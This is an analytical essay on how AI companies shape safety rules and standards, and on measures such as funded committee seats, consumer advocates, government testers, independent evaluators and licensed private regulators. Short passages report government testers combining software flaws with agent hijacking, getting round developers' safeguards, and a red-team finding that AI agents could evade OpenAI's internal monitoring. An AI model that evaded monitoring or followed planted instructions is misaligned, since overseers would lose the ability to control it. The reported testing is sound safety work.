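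Without documents, a warning also tends to raise only general concern about AI. In September 2026, a researcher resigning from Anthropic said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the warning jolted some members of Congress while senators were working on a safety bill. Such a warning can make legislators want a law, but it does little to help them draft one. By contrast, anyone could check the wording of the leaked bill.

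Lobbying registers and meeting logs attract even less attention. They made it possible to see who met regulators about the Volcker Rule and to count how many of the European Commission's registered AI meetings were with industry. But American lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on but not the wording it wanted. A reporter with both the meeting log and successive drafts of a rule can at least ask why a clause changed after a particular meeting. There is little evidence that publishing registers alone has changed any AI safety rule.

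### Campaigns and citizens' assemblies

Public campaigns have helped defeat AI proposals, most clearly the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Campaigns that improved a technical rule are much harder to find. Message tests and petition counts do not measure what happened to a law.

Campaigners sometimes choose a narrow target. In August 2025 PauseAI persuaded 60 British legislators to sign a letter accusing Google of breaking a safety commitment by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing details of the model's safety tests. The letter drew attention to a specific duty that few voters would have heard of. The commitment was voluntary, and the letter did not produce a binding rule.

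Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose a small group of residents at random, give them time to question experts, and ask for recommendations. The members could spend a weekend on whether developers should report near misses, which poll respondents could not be expected to do. But most other voters may never hear of the assembly, so it produces informed opinion more reliably than it raises salience.

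Belgium held a panel on AI with 60 residents in early 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council. Negotiators had agreed on the AI Act the previous December, so the panel came too late to affect the Act's main terms. No such panel is known to have changed a binding AI safety rule.

In France's climate convention, 150 citizens worked with legal experts and made 149 proposals in 2020, some drafted as legal text. President Macron had promised to put them forward "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many. Members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Citizens can evidently master a technical subject, but ministers can still ignore them if they don't expect other voters to punish them for it.

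### When attention fades

Officials often write a law's detailed rules after the public has lost interest, so companies may win back at that stage what they lost in the legislature. Culpepper largely accepts this, telling Gultasli in *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’* that scandals are "temporary punctuations" in a system that business usually dominates. But he thinks they can create lasting institutions, as when Upton Sinclair's novel about meatpacking, *The Jungle*, led to federal food regulation in 1906 after some 200 earlier bills had failed.

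One answer is to write the detailed rules before the public starts paying attention, as Albrecht did. Another is to make them hard to weaken afterwards. Alastair Mactaggart, a Californian property developer, was campaigning for a ballot measure on privacy in 2018 when news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Legislators passed their own law instead, partly because they could amend it later, and companies soon tried to weaken it. In 2020 Mactaggart returned with a measure of more than 50 pages, which allowed only amendments that strengthened the law. About 56% of voters approved it.

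The clause protected the statute better than it protected the rules that followed. Voters had created a privacy agency to write detailed regulations, and in 2025 the agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions after businesses and Governor Newsom objected. The final rules cover only systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Technology companies had also turned to other states. Culpepper says Amazon wrote the weaker privacy law that Virginia adopted.

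Attention to a scandal may last only weeks or months, and a campaign depends on continued funding and volunteers. A citizens' assembly usually dissolves once it has reported, although the German-speaking region of Belgium has a permanent citizens' council that follows up on recommendations. Duties to publish regularly probably last longest. American factories still report their toxic releases forty years after the law passed, and each year's figures give reporters and local campaigners something new to examine. A similar duty to publish AI incidents and draft test rules would attract fewer people than a scandal, but some of them would still be following the reports when officials revised the definitions. Developers would have good reasons to resist this duty, so its supporters may need a scandal to get it passed, as supporters of chemical reporting did after the Bhopal disaster.

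## Ways to offset industry influence without public attention

Companies influence obscure rules partly because they can afford to send people to every meeting, and partly because officials depend on them for information. Governments can reduce both advantages even if voters ignore the rule. They can pay other groups to take part, hire technical staff, change who pays for inspections, or move the decision to another body. The best evidence that such measures work comes from the regulation of electricity prices and factory pollution. In AI, most of these measures are new or untested, and people in publicly funded seats on standards committees report changing very little of the text.

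### Funded seats on standards committees

The EU pays four organisations to take part in European standards work: ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, the trade union confederation ETUC for workers, and SBS for small businesses. The money can cover running costs, studies, training and committee work (EU 2012 regulation on standards, chapter *Financing of European Standardisation*). Since 2017, ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have had the right to submit a formal opinion on a nearly finished draft, according to CEN and CENELEC. But EU law gives none of the four a vote (KAN, *Annex III organizations*). ECOS (2025) asked that the Commission give due weight to an unfavourable opinion before citing a standard.

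*Inclusive AI governance* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023), which draws on interviews from spring 2022, gives the most detailed account of what these seats achieve. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represents ETUC on JTC 21, had commented on a 60-page standard and found ETUC's suggestions in a single footnote. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC recalled that six years of work on a standard had changed one line of it. But David Filip, who works for Huawei and also takes part in JTC 21, said that even industry experts are lucky if one to three of their lines survive the editing. The small number of changes that ETUC and ANEC achieved is therefore weak evidence that companies shut other groups out.

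In a dispute over household appliances, the consumer group ANEC brought evidence from burns hospitals that the surface temperatures manufacturers then allowed were unsafe, but the industry representatives preferred to keep them. Giovannini thinks this was because safer materials would have cost more. In another case, a committee made up mainly of people from five large lift manufacturers chose a colour contrast for lift buttons that was too low for visually impaired people. The consumer group's seat did not prevent this, but the Commission refused to cite the standard.

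Funded representatives may have more effect on a committee's agenda. Filip credited Saint-Aubin with shaping the agenda of an international working group on trustworthy AI. ETUC has since contributed to JTC 21's standards on risk management and quality management, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*.

The institute proposed three ways to bring more civil society groups into JTC 21:

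- extend EU funding to new kinds of groups, such as those working on privacy, education or elections
- give more individual experts grants from StandICT, an EU programme that pays for time and travel, including for work in national delegations
- set up a central hub to train newcomers, follow the drafts and speak for groups that cannot attend

New funding categories would help groups that the current rules exclude. Those rules require an organisation to have mandates from groups in at least two thirds of EU countries, and no organisation at the institute's workshop had them. Grants for work in national delegations could have more effect on the final text, because the national bodies cast the votes. The hub would suit groups with little time. Giovannini once asked a coalition of fifteen AI policy organisations how to reword some vague requirements and received no reply. More money alone won't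 fix that, and Saint-Aubin said that even a better-funded group would struggle to find enough people willing to do the work.

### What one expert costs

This rough estimate of how many experts the EU's money could support assumes that an hour of an expert's time costs €60, including employer's contributions and office costs, and that a full-time year is 1,600 hours. An expert who follows a single standard spends six hours a month on it, the midpoint of the two to ten hours that Saint-Aubin reported. An expert who is active in a working group spends 300 hours a year, like the small-company owner whom Gornet interviewed. These part-time experts each make four trips a year to meetings, and a full-time expert makes eight, at €1,000 per trip.

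| Involvement over three years | Hours | Time | Travel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard | 216 | €12,960 | €12,000 | €24,960 |
| One working group | 900 | €54,000 | €12,000 | €66,000 |
| Full-time | 4,800 | €288,000 | €24,000 | €312,000 |

EISMEA, the EU agency that awards the grants, had €5.8 million for the four organisations in its 2026 call. If the money covers one year and they share it equally, each receives €1.45 million. A full-time expert costs €104,000 a year, or about 7% of that. An AI specialist at twice the hourly rate would cost about €200,000, or 14%.

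Each group could therefore afford someone on JTC 21, but AI is only one of the subjects the groups cover. ETUC also has task forces on machinery and protective equipment, according to CEN and CENELEC (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks a group would probably need more than one full-time expert to work on every AI standard relevant to it. Three full-time experts would take more than a fifth of an equal share of the call's funding. A privacy group outside the four gets nothing from this call and would have to find €66,000 elsewhere to keep one person in one working group. A company with €10 billion in annual revenue would spend about 0.001% of it on a full-time expert.

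The grants may also stop before a standard is finished. A standard takes two to five years to write, and the European Commission states in its 2025 call that a partnership agreement does not oblige it to award a grant each year. Participants told the institute that a representative who misses meetings loses the credibility needed to influence the text, so a group that loses one year's money could lose much of what it gained in earlier years.

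On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new regulation on standards (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). It would strengthen standards bodies' duty to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). But this duty would achieve little if those groups can't afford to take part. Three small-business organisations warned that making standards free to read could use up money that now pays for their experts (EUbusiness, *New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026). They also fear that the proposal would limit their role to standards that support EU law. Applying the same limit to consumer groups and unions could weaken them in the international committees where standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 begin.

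### Paying the other side in finance and energy

Finance Watch is the EU's main attempt to fund a general opponent of an industry lobby. Members of the European Parliament from several parties called for such a group in 2010, complaining that they heard almost only from banks. A later EU programme gave Finance Watch and the investors' group Better Finance up to €6 million between them for May 2017 to the end of 2020, or less than €2 million a year. Corporate Europe Observatory had estimated in 2014 that the financial industry spent more than €120 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. In setting up the programme, the EU acknowledged that neither group had found stable and significant funding independent of the industry. Finance Watch depends on money from the institutions it is supposed to criticise. It gave legislators expert arguments they would otherwise have lacked, but little evidence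 isolates its effect on any law.

California reimburses opposition groups case by case. A group that takes part in a proceeding before the state's utilities commission can claim its costs if it represents customers, would otherwise suffer financial hardship, and made a substantial contribution to the decision. The utility pays and recovers the money through customers' bills. This rewards groups for arguments officials can use, whereas an EU grant funds a group's activities whether or not they change anything. But the group must pay its lawyers and engineers while it waits for reimbursement, and the commission judges the value of its own critics' work. California's State Auditor found in 2013 that the commission often missed the legal deadline for deciding claims.

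Consumer advocates are usually public officials with a budget to represent utility customers, and research on them comes closest to measuring an effect on outcomes. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) compared American states and found that regulators allowed electricity companies lower returns in states with an advocate. Stephen Littlechild found that settlements negotiated by Florida's advocate produced most of the rate reductions for electricity customers over about 25 years. States that create an advocate may already be less friendly to utilities, so the comparison between states probably overstates the effect somewhat. Utility advocates could also point to prices as a clear measure of success, while an advocate for AI safety would find it harder to show that a change in a test protocol had been worth the cost.

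Offices of public participation are cheaper and do less. Congress authorised one at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in 1978, but the commission did not open it until 2021. Its staff help people follow proceedings and file comments. The 1978 law also allowed the commission to pay participants, but it has not done so. For AI rules, such an office could explain whom each clause of a draft affects. Fan and Yao's study of environmental rules suggests that groups most need this kind of help, because they differ most in their ability to find the obligations that matter to them. California's system, which pays groups after the decision, would do little for a group that never noticed the clause.

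### Government staff who can test the models

Officials who can test a model themselves have less need to accept a developer's account of it. Wei and colleagues say government and civil society urgently need more technical capacity, including full funding for NIST, the American standards agency that houses the federal AI testing centre. Drug regulators and bank supervisors have used this kind of expertise to resist industry influence.

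Low pay makes it harder for governments to hire technical experts. The standard American federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, and leading AI developers pay experienced researchers several times as much. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, far above normal civil service pay, and has built a larger team than its American counterpart. Even so, a government can probably compete only for people who want the work for reasons other than pay, and it may lose them to a developer after a few years.

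There is some evidence that capable public testers find security problems developers miss. In 2025 the American centre found two conventional software flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have taken over a user's session by combining them with agent hijacking, in which planted instructions trick an AI agent. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day. The British institute also found ways around safeguards at both OpenAI and Anthropic. These tests improved products, which is different from making a rule stricter. But an official who has broken a safeguard can better judge a developer's claim that a proposed test is impossible.

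The cost is small compared with the industry's budgets. Access is a harder problem, because the American and British testers need developers' consent. A developer that dislikes a result can offer less time or an older version of the model for the next test. The EU's AI Office can compel access but has few staff to do so. Testing bodies also need to retain staff through changes of government, and the disarray at the American centre in 2026 shows how quickly expertise can be lost.

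### Independent evaluators and who pays them

Outside evaluators could supply some of the expertise governments lack. In autumn 2026 the two leading American developers gave evaluators much deeper access than before. The table compares their terms, taken from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
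|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six staff of the non-profit METR, on terms similar to employees' | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope |
| Who may publish | METR, without a veto by Anthropic | Each assessor independently |
| What the developer can hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish than METR. The company likens METR's staff to the examiners governments place inside large banks. This comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't dismiss its examiner, while Anthropic entered this arrangement voluntarily. But METR is freer to disclose what it finds, since American bank examiners must keep their findings confidential.

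An outside evaluation has already led OpenAI to change how it monitors its internal AI agents. Two researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the monitoring. They reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that agents could avoid it in several ways, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, a form of training, when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. An official drafting a monitoring rule could use the published findings without relying on OpenAI's description of its own monitoring.

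Redactions make a developer's report less useful to readers. A developer has good reason to hide details that would help someone steal a model, but those details may also reveal that its security is poor. If the developer decides what counts as confidential, readers can't tell whether it removed the details to prevent theft or to hide poor security. A regulator could settle the question by reading the unredacted report.

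Payment can distort results even when nobody censors them. METR has said it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Other auditors may depend on fees from the companies they inspect. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

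The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure again than a model's willingness to deceive people. Still, Illinois could use a similar design for the audits its law requires from 2028, by collecting fees from developers and assigning the auditors itself. Random assignment would be difficult at first because so few organisations are qualified. Auditors can also come to share a company's outlook without taking its money. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues noted that auditors attend the same events as industry, and bank auditors had developed similar ties before the 2008 crisis.

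### Letting the Commission write contested standards

Some choices in a standard are political no matter who makes them. James Davenport, a computer scientist who represents Britain's standards body on JTC 21, gave the Ada Lovelace Institute the example of software that shortlists job applicants. He said no British or EU law specifies whether the shortlist should contain equal numbers of men and women or match the proportions among applicants, and he doubted that a committee of engineers should decide.

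Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a technology consultancy, propose dividing the work of setting standards between standards bodies and the European Commission. Under their plan, described in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, standards bodies would continue to write standards that make products work together or provide minimum protection for health and safety. The Commission would oversee the rest as "common specifications", which have the same legal effect as harmonised standards. These would cover products whose makers' interests conflict with those of other people, or cases where protecting those people is politically contested.

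In 2022 the Commission adopted common specifications that set detailed performance requirements for high-risk medical tests, including HIV tests, so it can set technical thresholds when it has experts to advise it. Several EU laws now allow common specifications, usually because standards arrive late, according to *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium. The AI Act and the Commission's October 2026 proposal also treat them as a fallback. Yeung and Shaw would make them the normal route for contested subjects.

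Having the Commission write the specifications on contested subjects, instead of the standards committee JTC 21, would open the drafting to more people. The public can usually comment on a draft specification through a Commission website, without joining a national standards body. But lobbyists would shift their efforts to Brussels, where industry already has most of the registered meetings on AI. National representatives then vote on the text, and the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that those on similar committees tend to come from trade and economy ministries. Somebody would also have to decide which subjects are contested, and Yeung and Shaw leave the exact test to further work. A company that expects to do better in JTC 21 would argue that its subject is merely technical.

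Even consumer groups are cautious about alternatives to standards. In *The Revision of the Standardisation Regulation*, ANEC asks the EU to use them only as a last resort and with full participation. ANEC would rather replace the outside consultants who assess standards with a permanent team inside the Commission, including legal and consumer experts. The lift case supports that idea, since an official check stopped a standard that ANEC could not change from within. The October proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) expects open-source communities to benefit, but does not suggest that a new committee would have fewer company employees on it.

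### Licensed private regulators

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary. Developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as an escape from an internal test.

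Ball expects private regulators to be faster and better informed than an agency, but recognizes that developers might choose the most lenient one. His remedy is to put all of a regulator's clients at risk if it is lax. If companies A and B sign up with regulator C, and C ignores B's violations until one of B's models causes a disaster, the commission could revoke C's licence. A would then lose its legal protection along with B, so A has a reason to avoid C. To keep the regulators independent, Ball suggests making their staff sell any shares in AI companies, barring recent industry employees from their boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who came from the industry.

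Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. American regulators recognised several private agencies to rate bonds, the issuers chose and paid them, and the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 crisis. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that the established agencies' ratings became more generous and less informative as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. The threat of revocation in Ball's proposal is stronger than anything the rating agencies faced, but the government may hesitate to use it. If one body certified most of the leading developers, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits. Ball's version of the commission would also lack broad power to write rules, so it could punish a weak standard only after the certifying body had behaved negligently.

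The proposal could still reduce information capture if the private bodies hired people whom the government can't afford. It would do less to reduce the risk that developers will shape the standards, since they would choose among the bodies that write them. Ball took much of the idea from a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies the system would cover.

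### Conflict-of-interest rules and earlier access

Officials may go easy on a company they hope to work for. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Waiting periods before an official can take an industry job are meant to weaken this incentive, but a long wait can also discourage skilled people from joining the government, which needs to hire some of them from the developers. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that government ethics reviews are less rigorous for AI than for older fields because the reviewers don't know the industry. Training the reviewers would cost little and would not exclude anyone.

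Wei and colleagues recommend independent money and computing power for universities, independent funding for auditors, and appointed public advocates. They want groups outside industry to have access before officials write the first draft, while the framing of a law is still undecided. Earlier access would address agenda-setting, the form of influence their interviewees mentioned most. However, consultation can slow rules for a technology that changes quickly. Most interviewees doubted that transparency alone would be enough, and many thought targeted measures could do little about officials who simply admire the industry. Wei and colleagues describe their recommendations as preliminary and did not test them.

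### How the measures compare

The table ranks the measures by evidence that they change decisions or behaviour, most of which comes from fields other than AI.

| Measure | Influence it addresses | Evidence | Likely way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors whom companies neither choose nor pay | Information capture | Strong for pollution, untested for AI | Too few qualified auditors, or too little access |
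| Paid intervenors and consumer advocates | Unequal participation | Moderate for advocates in energy, weaker for payments to intervenors | Late payment, or no clear measure of success |
| Government technical staff | Information capture | Moderate, from case studies and tests of models | Loss of staff, access or political support |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Hopes of an industry job | Moderate for the problem, weaker for the remedy | Experts avoid government work |
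| Funded seats on standards committees | Unequal participation | Weak, from a few interviews | No vote and too few people |
| Common specifications | Private control of drafting | Weak, though the Commission has written some | Lobbyists move to the Commission |
| Licensed private regulators | Officials' lack of expertise | Weak, with a bad precedent in credit ratings | Regulators compete to be lenient |

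None of these measures does much about structural power. A well-staffed testing institute can tell a governor how dangerous a model is, and a paid advocate can explain why a rule is too weak. The governor may still soften the rule because the developer employs thousands of people in the state and could build its next data centre elsewhere.
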